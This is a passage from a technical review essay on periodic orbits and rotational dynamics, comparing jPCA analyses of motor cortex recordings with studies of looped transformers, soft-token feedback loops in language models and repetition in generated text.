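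Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these curves with the training of neural networks, where each step changes the network's weights. They recorded the 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, over 1,500 consecutive steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. They randomly projected the weights into 30,000 dimensions to make the calculation feasible. The plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component accounted for more of the variance, as it would in a random walk with a steady drift.

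Yet the network was learning, and it eventually classified 71% of its validation images correctly. These plots look much the same whether or not training is aimless, so the resemblance does not mean that it is.

The motor cortex result is less exposed to this problem than a plot of a single trajectory. The same matrix M has to fit 27 or more conditions at once, and unrelated random walks would turn in different directions and largely cancel out. But similar reaches produce similar activity, so the conditions are not independent. A fair null model must include this similarity as well as the smoothness.

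### Surrogates that keep the covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a null model of this kind in *Structure in neural population recordings*. Phase-randomised surrogates preserve the autocorrelation of one series, whereas theirs preserve the main correlations of a whole population. They treat the recordings as a three-way table Z of times, neurons and conditions. After subtracting the means, they calculate the covariance between every two times i and j,

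Σ(i, j) = Σ Z(i, k, c) Z(j, k, c),

where the sum on the right runs over all neurons k and conditions c. If activity changes slowly, neighbouring times have a high covariance, so this matrix describes the data's smoothness. Two similar matrices describe how alike the neurons are and how alike the conditions are.

Many sets of artificial data would have these means and covariances. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021), which applies the method to recordings of responses to sounds, explains how to choose among them. One draws the surrogates from the most random (maximum-entropy) probability distribution that matches the means and covariances on average. The surrogates can match the covariances across times only, across times and neurons, or across all three. The last version is the strictest because its surrogates have the most in common with the data.

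The analyst then applies jPCA to each surrogate and compares the fits with that of the real data. Because jPCA searches for the best plane in every surrogate too, the comparison also accounts for that search. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019) ran the test on recordings from people with paralysis, and explains that such a comparison is needed because an experimenter can find many specific patterns by chance in data with so many dimensions.

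In these surrogates, no neuron consistently leads another. For a population to rotate in a consistent direction, some neurons have to lead others, so the correlation between neuron A's activity now and neuron B's later must differ from the correlation between B's now and A's later. The surrogates preserve correlations across time and correlations across neurons separately, but not how the two combine. The mathematics of the method implies that their covariances are the same forwards and backwards in time. A single surrogate may still rotate by chance, but it is equally likely to rotate in either direction.

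Elsayed and Cunningham found that the equation fitted the motor cortex data better than it fitted surrogate data with the same covariances across time, neurons and reaches. Smoothness over time, similarity among neurons and similarity among reaches are therefore not enough to explain the rotations.

*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) applied the test to a different task, in which a sudden load pushed a monkey's arm about 3 centimetres out of place and the monkey corrected for it. The study reports rotations in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch and body position, and compares them with 1,000 surrogates. But the neural rotations were no longer significant when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle recordings. A negative result for muscles may therefore partly reflect the small number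 of signals. Churchland and colleagues had 6 to 12 muscle recordings per data set, though they report that the small number did not explain the weak rotations they found in muscle activity.

Passing the test does not answer Lebedev and colleagues' objection. Their simulated neurons fire in a fixed order, which the surrogates do not reproduce, so the simulation might well pass the test too.

### A rule or a sequence

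Churchland and colleagues saw the rotations as a sign that the state of motor cortex just before a reach determines the activity that follows. They showed that two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second in one data set, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This makes the idea plausible, but the size and phase of both rotations, as well as an offset, could be set separately for each reach. With that much freedom, a close fit to a short, smooth curve is not very surprising.

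In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) defended the dynamical-systems view against the older view that neurons represent quantities such as the hand's velocity. Lebedev and colleagues say that activity in that paper's simulated neurons also rotated when the neurons fired in a consistent sequence, and they count this as support for their own explanation. They also suspect that some of the shuffles that removed the rotations merely made the data unsuitable for jPCA.

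Some evidence for a rule does not depend on jPCA. If a linear rule such as x′ = Mx governs the activity, scaling or adding starting states scales or adds the responses that follow, so every condition is a mixture of a few basic population responses. If the neurons instead follow a few outside signals, every neuron is a mixture of those signals. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) compared the two descriptions. The conditions had the simpler structure in every motor cortex data set, while the neurons did in every data set from visual cortex, which responds to outside images. Among the motor cortex models the paper examined, only those with an internal rule matched the data.

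jPCA does not find strong rotations in every smooth recording from a moving animal. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (Lara, Cunningham and Churchland, 2018) found that single neurons in the supplementary motor area, which also helps to control movement, respond in similarly complex ways, but their population activity does not rotate. In motor cortex itself, the rotations are weak or missing when a monkey grasps an object instead of reaching.

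*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) attributes the rotations to waves of activity that travel through the neurons. It lists applications of jPCA to many brain areas in monkeys, humans, mice and rats, and to tasks as different as grasping, judging time and making decisions. This wide use does not show that all these areas share a mechanism, since neurons could become active in a consistent order for a different reason in each area.

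The activity could be a wave and still follow a rule, because connections between neurons could produce the wave. It is harder to tell whether the activity of motor cortex is enough to determine what it does next. The 2021 study argues that signals returning from the limb may contribute to the rotations. If so, x is only part of the state, and x′ = Mx describes the typical course of a movement but is not the rule that produces it. Settling this would require pushing the neurons into an unusual state and checking whether their activity then changes as M predicts, rather than recording more undisturbed reaches.

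Recordings of a residual stream can be arranged in the same kind of three-way table, with sublayers in place of times, units in place of neurons and texts in place of conditions. Covariance-matched surrogates would keep the gradual accumulation across layers that Fernando and Guitchounts's permuted control destroyed. If the surrogates produced similar loops in a PCA plot, the loops would need no further explanation. If the real loops were much stronger, some units would probably be changing consistently earlier than others, but one would still have to measure distances in the full stream to find out whether it ever returns to an earlier state.

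## Looped language models: orbits in a block that is applied repeatedly

The repeated block of a looped language model can have periodic orbits in the textbook sense, unlike the layers of an ordinary transformer. In February 2025, Geiping and colleagues reported that the state of their looped model circles on some tokens. Later work suggests that this is rare. The circling is probably not an unstable orbit, and some of it may be a slow approach to a fixed point.

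### A core that starts from noise

The model, Huginn, has two opening layers (the prelude), a four-layer core that it repeats, and two closing layers (the coda). Its hidden state has 5,280 numbers per token and starts as random noise.

The core receives the embedded text e again at every repeat. Geiping and colleagues explain this by comparing it to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and uses the data at each one. The effect of the random initial state can fade when e is supplied at every repeat, whereas the final state would depend on that initial state if e entered only at the start.

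The number of repeats varied randomly during training, with an average of 32. The model was trained only to predict the next token, so no term in the objective explicitly pushed the state towards a fixed point or a cycle.

However, the core must have at least one fixed point for every text. It ends by rescaling its output to a standard size, so it maps a bounded region into itself, and Brouwer's theorem applies as it does to Jones's loop. The theorem does not establish whether the fixed point attracts nearby states.

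Because attention only looks back, a token's state can keep moving either through its own dynamics or because an earlier token is still moving.

### Tokens that settle, circle or drift

Geiping and colleagues ran the core 128 times, treated the last state as an approximate limit, and plotted each token's distance from it at every repeat. They also applied principal component analysis to the states of all tokens in a text and plotted individual tokens along the first six components, in three pairs.

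Many tokens converged. Others circled in all three plots, such as the "3" in a maths question about Claire, who makes a 3-egg omelette every morning. A few, which the paper calls "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction. One example was the token "wrong" in a message from a user who wanted to build a bomb because someone at school had wronged them. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits may help with arithmetic and that a slider could count repeats, but they did not test either idea.

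The distance plots are weak evidence for any particular kind of motion. They show each state's distance from the state at repeat 128, so the distance must reach zero there even if the state is still circling or drifting. The component plots are better evidence, but smooth motion can produce loops in them too, as the motor cortex debate showed.

The best evidence comes from Geiping and colleagues, who ran the same texts from up to five random starting states. Each token settled, circled or drifted in the same way every time, so the orbits are unlikely to be accidents of one starting state. But the researchers examined only a few texts and did not report multipliers for the orbits.

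### A spiral that looks like an orbit

A state can circle for a long time while converging to a fixed point. Let s* be the fixed point and J the derivative of the core there. Close to s*, each repeat changes the deviation according to

s(i+1) − s* ≈ J (s(i) − s*).

If J has a pair of complex eigenvalues of size r and angle ω, in the corresponding plane each repeat rotates the deviation by ω and scales it by r (in suitable coordinates). If r is below 1, the state spirals inwards.

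Suppose that r is 0.98 and ω is 22.5 degrees, so that the state makes a full turn every 16 repeats. The radius shrinks by only 2% per repeat:

| Repeats | Full turns | Radius left |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 72% |
| 32 | 2 | 52% |
| 64 | 4 | 27% |
| 128 | 8 | 8% |
| 256 | 16 | 0.6% |

The only periodic orbit here is a stable fixed point, but a plot of the first 64 repeats would show four nested loops around it, which could easily be mistaken for an orbit. A real eigenvalue of −0.98 can be just as misleading, because the state then jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other and seems to have period 2.

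A search for close returns would not expose the mistake. In this example, each state is separated from the state 16 repeats later by 28% of the current radius. Since the radius keeps shrinking, this distance falls to 8% of the original radius after 64 repeats and to 2% after 128. It eventually drops below any fixed ε, as does the distance at every other period. The ratio of the return distance to the current size of the loop is more informative, because it stays at 28% for the spiral but would fall towards zero on an attracting cycle of period 16.

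*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of such an approach by repeatedly applying a simple random network to a state of eight numbers. As the state converged, the direction of its steps turned well past a right angle and then back again, which the paper attributes to complex eigenvalues. With stronger connections, the steps stopped shrinking and the state circled indefinitely within a bounded region.

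### Longer runs, restarts and derivatives

The easiest check is to run the core for longer. Between repeats 64 and 256, the spiral above would shrink from 27% of its original radius to 0.6%, while an attracting cycle would keep its size. But a spiral with eigenvalues of size 0.999 takes almost 700 repeats to lose half its radius, so a loop whose size seems constant may still be shrinking.

A loop that keeps its size is not necessarily periodic. If each repeat turns the state by one radian around a circle, the state never returns exactly to an earlier point, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. This motion is called quasi-periodic, and over time it fills a closed curve.

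The derivative can settle cases that longer runs leave open. One solves s = R(e, s) for the fixed point, for example with Newton's method, which can also find fixed points that repel nearby states. The eigenvalues of the derivative at that point then show whether small deviations from it shrink. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that if all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the influence of a nearby starting state fades exponentially. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, this analysis reveals little.

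To test whether a cycle of k states is stable, one has to multiply the derivatives at all k states and take the eigenvalues of the product. Checking the eigenvalues of each derivative separately is not enough, as *Non-Normal Route to Chaos* (2026) warns. For example, suppose one step sends the deviation (a, b) to (2b, 0) and the next sends (a, b) to (0, 2a). Each step's matrix has only zero eigenvalues, but the two steps together send (0, b) to (0, 4b).

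The table shows what each check should find.

| Motion | Longer run | Different starts | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying spiral | The loop shrinks to a point | Nearby starts reach the same point | Complex pair smaller than 1 at the fixed point |
| Attracting cycle | The states repeat ever more exactly | Nearby starts join the same cycle, perhaps at different points | All multipliers of the cycle smaller than 1 |
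| Attracting quasi-periodic motion | The loop keeps its size, but no state repeats exactly | Nearby starts reach the same closed curve | No average growth or shrinkage along the curve, shrinkage towards it |
| Unstable orbit | The state leaves, unless it started exactly on the orbit or on a path leading into it | Almost no starts stay near it | At least one multiplier larger than 1 |

The restarts by Geiping and colleagues are evidence against an unstable orbit. Nearby states move away from such an orbit, so several random starts would be very unlikely to all reach one and stay there. Persistent motion from many starts suggests an attracting set, or a spiral that has not yet died out.

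There are two exceptions. An orbit with a multiplier of 1.01 per repeat would take about 70 repeats to double a deviation, so a state that came near it could linger. The second exception is a chaotic attractor, which attracts trajectories from many starting states and contains unstable orbits. But a trajectory would follow each of those orbits only briefly, and trajectories from different starting states would separate rather than keep tracing the same loop.

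### How many tokens circle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how often Huginn's tokens fail to settle. They ran the core 128 times on every token in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. For each token, they computed the cosine similarity between every state and the final state. This similarity is 1 when the two states point in the same direction.

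They counted a token as a fixed point if at least 90% of these similarities were 0.95 or higher. For the remaining tokens, they subtracted any straight-line trend and used a Fourier transform to find the strongest wave. They called a token an orbit if this wave rose and fell by at least 0.05 and completed at least two cycles, and a slider if it had no such wave but the similarity rose steadily by at least 0.05.

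Only about 0.02% of tokens did not settle. The share rose to 0.14% when the problem followed the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, which told the model to be a careful and curious assistant. With that prompt, 2.8% of problems had at least one token that did not settle. When meaningless padding of the same length replaced the prompt, the share of tokens was 0.05%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

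Blayney and colleagues caution that the exact percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, which they chose by looking at the trajectories. The rule for fixed points is loose. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so a state could circle forever on a loop almost a third as wide as the state vector is long and still count as settled. The rule for orbits does not require an oscillation to stay the same size, so a spiral with eigenvalues of size 0.995, which would keep 53% of its radius after 128 repeats, could count as an orbit. The percentages are best read as how often oscillations are large and slow to fade.

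They also classified the states between the core's layers, and for the same token they often found an orbit after one layer and a fixed point after another. They suspect that some of their "unknown" cases are misclassified orbits. The mixture of orbits and fixed points probably comes from the classification thresholds. If the state after one layer truly stops changing, and earlier tokens have settled, the following layers receive the same input at every repeat, so their output must also be constant.

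When the core reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer stops changing from one repeat to the next, but it usually differs between layers. A plot of the state after every layer therefore shows a closed loop, completed once per repeat. Blayney and colleagues show such loops in a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. These loops resemble the cycles that Luís and Rodrigues define for alternating summer and winter rules.

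Other studies also find that most tokens settle. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small model of the same design with an average of eight repeats. Logan counted a token as still moving if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its predicted probabilities at consecutive repeats was more than 0.001. The typical token stopped by repeat six. About 10% were still moving at repeat eight, and only 0.1% at repeat sixteen.

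The average change in the predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.00054 at repeat eight to 0.0000085 at repeat sixteen. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the deviation, so the deviations shrank by about 23% per repeat. An oscillation that faded this quickly would be almost invisible after one or two dozen repeats. However, deviations at a few tokens could shrink much more slowly without this showing in the average, and Logan trained only one model at this size.

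Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured the state itself and counted a token as converged once each repeat changed its state by less than 2%. They found that tokens in Huginn converge at different depths, and that later tokens sometimes converge before earlier ones. However, their criterion would count a slowly circling state as converged. A state that moves 9 degrees per repeat around a circle whose radius is 10% of the state's length changes by only about 1.6% each time.

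A looped model's steps can become small without its state converging. Blayney and colleagues found this in Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance that does not receive its input again at each repeat. Its state kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

### An unstable fixed point with a loop around it

Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, used looped networks small enough to analyse fully. Each had a state of 16 numbers and had to classify an input as positive or negative, sometimes after the input had disappeared. Kim then gradually strengthened the evidence against one classification and followed the fixed point that represented that classification.

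In many networks, this fixed point merged with another and vanished. In a few, it survived but became unstable when a pair of complex eigenvalues, 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, reached magnitude 1. Their angle is about 0.151 radians, or one turn every 42 repeats. Just past this threshold, the state moved away from the fixed point but stayed within a bounded region without settling. With stronger evidence, it escaped. This sequence is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which in its standard form creates an attracting closed curve around the fixed point.

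The fixed point is by definition an unstable periodic orbit of period 1. But the visible loop is the motion around that point, and if the loop attracts nearby states, it is not an unstable orbit. Someone watching only the trajectory would see the loop and miss the unstable point in the middle, which Kim found by solving the network's equations.

The example also shows that the linear part of the update is not enough to determine stability. Kim built the networks so that this part alone had eigenvalues no larger than 0.90, which would make every deviation shrink. The eigenvalues of the full derivative still reached 1, because the attention and MLP blocks contribute to it too. Blayney and colleagues report a value of only 0.24 for the linear part of Huginn's update, but that value alone doesn't show that deviations shrink there either.

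The behaviour depended strongly on the random weights before training. Among ten networks trained on the same version of the task, five lost the fixed point in a merger, one underwent the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, and four did neither. All ten solved the task perfectly. Results from such small networks cannot establish how common circling is in language models, but they do show that training can produce it without improving accuracy.

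### Does the motion affect the answers?

A state can keep circling after the model's prediction has settled. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn at each token once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing. It scored 5.56 instead of 5.63 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a difference well within the standard error of about 0.4. Logan stopped at each token once the predictions were stable, and matched the accuracy of eight repeats of the block with an average of 4.94. Late motion therefore seems to matter little on average, but these averages are weak evidence about the few tokens whose states circle.

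Blayney and colleagues examined the problem whose orbit was largest. The share of attention heads that focused on the first token varied somewhat as the state circled, but the other attention measures stayed nearly constant. This suggests that the circling did not change how the core generally worked, but they did not test whether it changed the answer.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, intervened directly in the motion of two small looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. For each puzzle, they found a fixed point that gave the correct solution, computed the derivative there and identified the slowest-fading kind of motion. In one model, FPRM, the state typically flipped from side to side at every step. In the other, HRM, it turned by about 4 degrees per step, so a full turn would take about 90 steps. They kept only cases in which the slowest-fading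 motion was oscillatory, so the results do not show how often such oscillation occurs.

Once the state was close to the fixed point, they halved or removed the slow oscillation and let the model continue as usual. The effect on the rest of the state closely matched the prediction from the derivative. At this stage, the oscillation was a leftover that delayed convergence. Removing it cut the median time to settle from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. In FPRM, the decoded answer stayed the same.

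FPRM's flipping motion may have been useful before the answer stabilised. When Park and Rusch continually halved it during that period, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of motion in a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8). Halving the flipping after the answer had stabilised had no effect.

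The early result is suggestive, but the two intervals overlap, and the drop could be small. The early flipping may also differ from the slow motion near the fixed point, because Park and Rusch estimated its direction from recent steps instead of the derivative. The experiment is still better evidence than the shape of a trajectory, and one could repeat it in Huginn. If damping the circling on the "3" in the omelette question made the model stop answering seven dozen, while an equally large change in another direction did not, the motion would probably be part of the calculation.

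## Feeding a model its own output: periodic orbits that have been proved

The strongest evidence for periodic orbits in a language model comes from the feedback loop that Jones studied, in which each step is a complete pass through the model. Jones proved that this loop has three periodic orbits, all of which attract nearby states. The loop also appears to have unstable orbits, but the evidence for them is numerical. Ordinary generated text often repeats as well, but only part of the system's state repeats with it.

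### The soft-token map

Most of the detailed work used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model with 24 layers. The fixed prompt, 37 tokens long, tells the model that it is talking with another AI and ends with a greeting. From the vector x that follows the prompt, the model computes a score for each of its 151,936 tokens, and the loop then replaces x with

F(x) = Σ p(t) e(t), where p = softmax(z(x)/T).

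Here z(x) is the list of scores, e(t) is the embedding of token t, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The temperature T controls how evenly softmax spreads the probability. If " it" has probability 0.6 and " there" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. Jones calls F the soft-token map. It simplifies Soft Thinking, an inference method that feeds back similar averages but lets the context grow.

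Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector that the loop adds to the residual stream at one middle layer. Both settings stay constant during a run, so the map does too. It is also smooth, and its derivative has a simple form:

DF(x) = (1/T) C J.

J describes how the model's final hidden state responds to a change in x, and C is the covariance matrix of the token embeddings under the probabilities p. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1−p and embeddings a and b, then C is p(1−p)(a−b)(a−b)ᵀ. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one of them has probability 0.99. Small deviations therefore grow most easily when the probability is spread across tokens with different embeddings.

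At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T shrinks all deviations, so every trajectory converges to a single fixed point. At very low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, and the loop behaves like a model that always picks the most likely token and keeps only the last one. Jones found chaos at temperatures in between.

The transformer's layers are essential to this behaviour. Jones shows that if the final hidden state were simply x, a quantity resembling energy would fall at every step, so the loop could never cycle. (This holds for models like Qwen2.5-0.5B, which use the same embeddings for input and output.)

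### Repeating text and chaos

Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. Without steering, eleven of fourteen models became chaotic at some temperatures. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B was chaotic at about 21% of the settings in one region. Huginn, the looped model from the previous section, showed convergence and an oscillatory instability but no chaos.

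A run counted as chaotic if tiny deviations grew on average and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. Most runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so some of these labels are wrong. When Jones extended 192 runs labelled chaotic from each of two regions to 100,000 steps, 176 from the first region and 143 from the second never became periodic. The rest were long transients that settled on a cycle.

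The loop settles on a periodic orbit in windows between the chaotic settings, and its most probable tokens then form a repeating text. For example, one orbit of period 3 produces a blank line, "The" and " existence" over and over. At the same settings, a different starting state leads to an orbit of period 2, which gives " is it is it".

As Jones changed the steering strength, the period-3 orbit lost its stability and an attracting orbit of period 6 replaced it, followed by orbits of period 12, 24 and so on. In maps with a single smooth hump, such as the logistic map, the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692. The corresponding ratios in the language model were 14.93, 3.12, 4.50, 4.62, 4.662, 4.667 and 4.6688. The early ratios depend on the path taken through the settings, but the late ones are very close to the constant. This is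 good evidence that the 896-dimensional map behaves almost like a one-dimensional one in this region.

The text can repeat even when the state does not. Jones found 182 chaotic runs along one line of settings under a different steering vector, and in 65 of them the text repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps. In one of these runs, the winning token at a certain place in the text was always the same, but its probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

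### From a candidate to a proof

A simulation that returns to within rounding error of an earlier state suggests an orbit but does not prove it. To find the orbit more precisely, one can solve F^k(x) = x, where F^k means k applications of F. Newton's method starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the correction

x → x − (DF^k(x) − I)⁻¹ (F^k(x) − x),

where I is the identity matrix. This also works for unstable orbits, because it uses the derivative to jump towards the solution and does not wait for the trajectory to get there.

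The logistic map x → 4x(1−x) has a period-2 point at about 0.34549. If we guess 0.35 and apply the map twice, we get 0.3276, which is about four times as far from the true point. Newton's method also uses the slope of the two-step map, which is −3.936 at 0.35. It corrects the guess by (0.3276 − 0.35)/(1 + 3.936), or about −0.00454. The new guess is 0.34546, which reduces the error from 0.0045 to 0.00003.

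To turn this into a proof, one shows that an interval must contain a solution. Let g(x) = F²(x) − x, whose slope near the solution is about −5, and let N(x) = x + g(x)/5. Any x that N leaves unchanged has g(x) = 0, so it returns to itself after two steps. Throughout the interval from 0.3454 to 0.3456, the slope of N lies between −0.0008 and 0.0008, and N moves the midpoint by less than 0.00001. N therefore maps the interval into a much smaller part of itself. A continuous function that does this must leave some point in the interval unchanged, and because N also shrinks distances, there is only one such point.

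The logistic map sends the interval to values near 0.904, well outside it, so the solution is not a fixed point and its period is 2. The multiplier lies between −4.01 and −3.99 everywhere in the interval, so the orbit is unstable.

A computer can do all this with interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. It rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true result always lies between them.

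Jones applied a version of this method to the full transformer, with all 24 layers and the complete vocabulary. For the period-8 orbit, the unknowns are eight states of 896 numbers each, or 7,168 in total. The proof puts a box around each state, extending about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹³ in every direction, and shows that these boxes contain exactly one solution. The first state also differs from the states one, two and four steps later, so the orbit does not have a shorter period. A second proof shows that orbits of period 2 and period 3 both exist at the same settings.

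Jones also proved that all three orbits attract nearby states. An orbit does so if some power of the derivative around its cycle shrinks every deviation. For the orbits of period 2 and 3, the bounds on the first and second powers were too large, because some deviations grow before they shrink. But the eighth power, which represents eight trips around the cycle, multiplies the largest component of any small deviation by at most 0.000000019 for the period-2 orbit and 0.0011 for the period-3 orbit.

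The theorems guarantee attraction only from extremely close by, within about 10⁻²⁰⁵ of a point of the orbit in the period-2 case. They do not establish which orbit the loop reaches from its usual starting state. They also apply to an unusual way of running a model, in which it feeds back a mixture of competing tokens. The period-2 orbit, for instance, seems to need this mixture, since it never appeared at any of the steering strengths tested when Jones let the model feed back only its most probable token.

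### The unstable orbits

Interval proofs also work for unstable orbits, as the logistic example shows, but Jones has not published such a proof for this loop. The numerical evidence is still fairly strong, for example for the unstable partner of the " is it" orbit.

At one temperature, the attracting orbit exists only below a steering strength of about 0.0628. As the strength rises towards this value, the orbit approaches an unstable orbit of the same period, and the two merge and vanish. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold. Let u measure the distance from the merging point along the critical direction, and let ε be the steering strength minus its critical value. Near the fold, one round of the orbit (two steps of the loop) changes u to approximately

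u + aε + bu², with a ≈ −4.83 and b ≈ −25.4.

Jones computed both coefficients from the model's derivatives, without fitting them to trajectories. Below the critical value, ε is negative and two values of u stay unchanged, one for each orbit. The orbits' multipliers are 1 ± 2√(ab|ε|). At ε = −0.00001, they are about 0.93 for the attracting orbit and 1.07 for the unstable one.

Just above the critical value there is no such orbit, but trajectories still slow down where it used to be. At ε = 0.00001, a round changes u by as little as 0.00005, and the model takes 71 rounds to cross a short stretch around that place. A search for close returns would report an orbit of period 2 there, but solving the equation for the orbit would show that none exists at those settings.

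The formula for u also predicts how long these slow passages last. Jones tested this at four other folds by forecasting the lengths of 48 passages before the runs. Forty-two forecasts were correct to within one round. The six misses all came from one fold, where the passages were 3.1% to 5.2% shorter than predicted.

The total of 42 slightly overstates the accuracy, because it combines two stages with different main forecasts. In the first stage, the main forecast was right in 23 of 24 cases, and a backup formula was right in all 24. Jones then made the backup the main forecast, and it was right in 18 of the next 24. Both stages therefore failed the strict criterion that every forecast be within one round, but the accuracy is still impressive for a formula with no fitted parameters.

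An unstable period-6 orbit allows a more direct test of instability. It has one multiplier of 1.2625, and the others are below 0.001. It lies on the boundary between starting states that lead to two different attracting orbits. At one temperature, the loop's usual starting state falls exactly on this boundary. The closer the loop's temperature is to this value, the longer the loop should stay near the unstable orbit before leaving. Since deviations grow by a factor of 1.2625 every six steps, shrinking the temperature difference by a factor of e (about 2.72) should add 6/ln(1.2625), or 25.74, steps. Jones measured 25.78 steps on one side of the boundary temperature and 25.75 on the other.

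Unstable orbits also seem to shape the chaotic motion, as they do in physical systems. After the period-doubling sequence, the period-3 orbit still exists but is unstable. In one chaotic run, all the states in a band 0.028 wide lay within 0.00001 of the surface along which trajectories leave that orbit.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues had already found unstable cycles in other trained networks in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023). They studied recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply the same weights to a hidden state, with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network is linear as long as no unit changes sign, so one can guess the signs at every step of a cycle, solve a linear equation and check whether the solution has those signs.

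For example, suppose that each step replaces a number z with 1 − 3z if z is positive and with 1 + z/2 otherwise. If we guess that a period-2 orbit has one positive and one negative point, the equations give 0.6 and −0.8, which fits the guess. The multiplier is −3 × 1/2 = −1.5, so the orbit is unstable. If we guess that both points are negative, the equations give 2 for both, which contradicts the guess.

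With M units and k steps there are about 2^(Mk) possible guesses, far too many to try in a large network. SCYFI, an algorithm by Eisenmann and colleagues, uses the signs of each failed solution as its next guess, and this usually leads to a cycle quickly. In a network trained to imitate the voltage of a rodent neuron, it found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking, as well as several unstable objects. Each cycle it finds is exact up to rounding, but a search of limited length can miss others.

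### Repetition in ordinary text

Ordinary generated text only gets longer, so only a projection of the state can repeat, such as the last twenty tokens. This repetition is very common when a model always picks the most probable token. Farid had GPT-2 continue 40 prompts in this way for 320 tokens each, and 37 of the texts ended in loops, which were 4 to 53 tokens long.

The model's full state had not repeated exactly in these loops. Farid measured the gap between the score of each repeated token and that of the highest-scoring alternative. The smallest gap in a cycle was typically 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth, but it would have been the same in every cycle if the state had returned exactly. At temperature 0.5, a gap of 0.36 makes the alternative about half as likely as the repeated token, while a gap of 3.63 makes it less than a thousandth as likely.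 In most loops the gap eventually levels off, and the hidden state approaches a periodic pattern even as the text keeps growing.

Farid also made recurrence plots of GPT-2's final hidden state over 576 tokens. Across ten prompts, the median DET (the share of recurrent points that lie on diagonal lines) was 0.67 at temperature 0.3, 0.32 at 0.9 and 0.17 at 1.6. The text often loops at the lowest temperature, is usually coherent at the middle one and is incoherent at the highest. DET therefore reflects the decline in repetition as sampling becomes more random.

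But these values are weak evidence for a periodic orbit. The distance threshold was set so that 5% of all pairs of states counted as returns at every temperature, so even incoherent text had returns. The values are also hard to compare between systems. A mechanical oscillator that Farid analysed in the same way had a median DET of 0.42 even when noise dominated its motion, which is higher than GPT-2's value for coherent text. A comparison with surrogate texts that have the same word frequencies and repeated phrases would test whether the hidden states add anything to the repetition in the words.

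Text can return to an earlier state when each output becomes the model's next input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The paraphrases tended to alternate between two groups of similar wordings. In one example, the seventh and ninth versions begin with "In this way" and call the filibuster a "safeguard", while the eighth begins with "In this manner" and calls it a "protection".

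Wang and colleagues measured this by scoring each text's similarity to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. For English sentences, the average score ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The alternation continued when they switched between prompts or between models.

Consecutive paraphrases differed more than paraphrases two rounds apart, which is better evidence of period 2 than a high score alone, because a text that hardly changes would also score close to 1. The score of 0.87 for translating back and forth is less informative because that task alternates between two languages by design. Most scores are well below 1, so the paraphrases usually returned to similar wording rather than to the same text. This could fairly be called an approximate cycle of period 2, though sampling makes it partly random.

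### One pass is one step

The proofs for the soft-token map do not help decide whether the residual stream follows an orbit from layer to layer, because a single step of Jones's loop is a pass through all 24 layers. On the period-8 orbit, the stream at layer 12 returns to the same value every eight passes, but within any one pass it need not resemble the stream at layer 5 or layer 20.

Suppose a network turns every number x into −x. Starting from 1 and fed its own output, it alternates between 1 and −1, an orbit of period 2. One such network might turn 1 into −1 in a single layer, while another might take it from 1 to 7, then to 3 and finally to −1. Both have the same orbit under feedback. The proofs constrain only the input and output of a complete pass, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts made their claim about the path through the layers within a pass.

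## Untrained networks and other null models for interpretability findings

The surrogates for crayfish and rat recordings were artificial series. With a neural network, a researcher can also replace the system that produced the recording. They keep the architecture and the texts, draw new weights at random and repeat the whole analysis. If the finding persists, training is not needed to explain it. This control isn't available for crayfish, because nobody can grow one with the same anatomy and random connections. An untrained language model can be created with a few lines of code.

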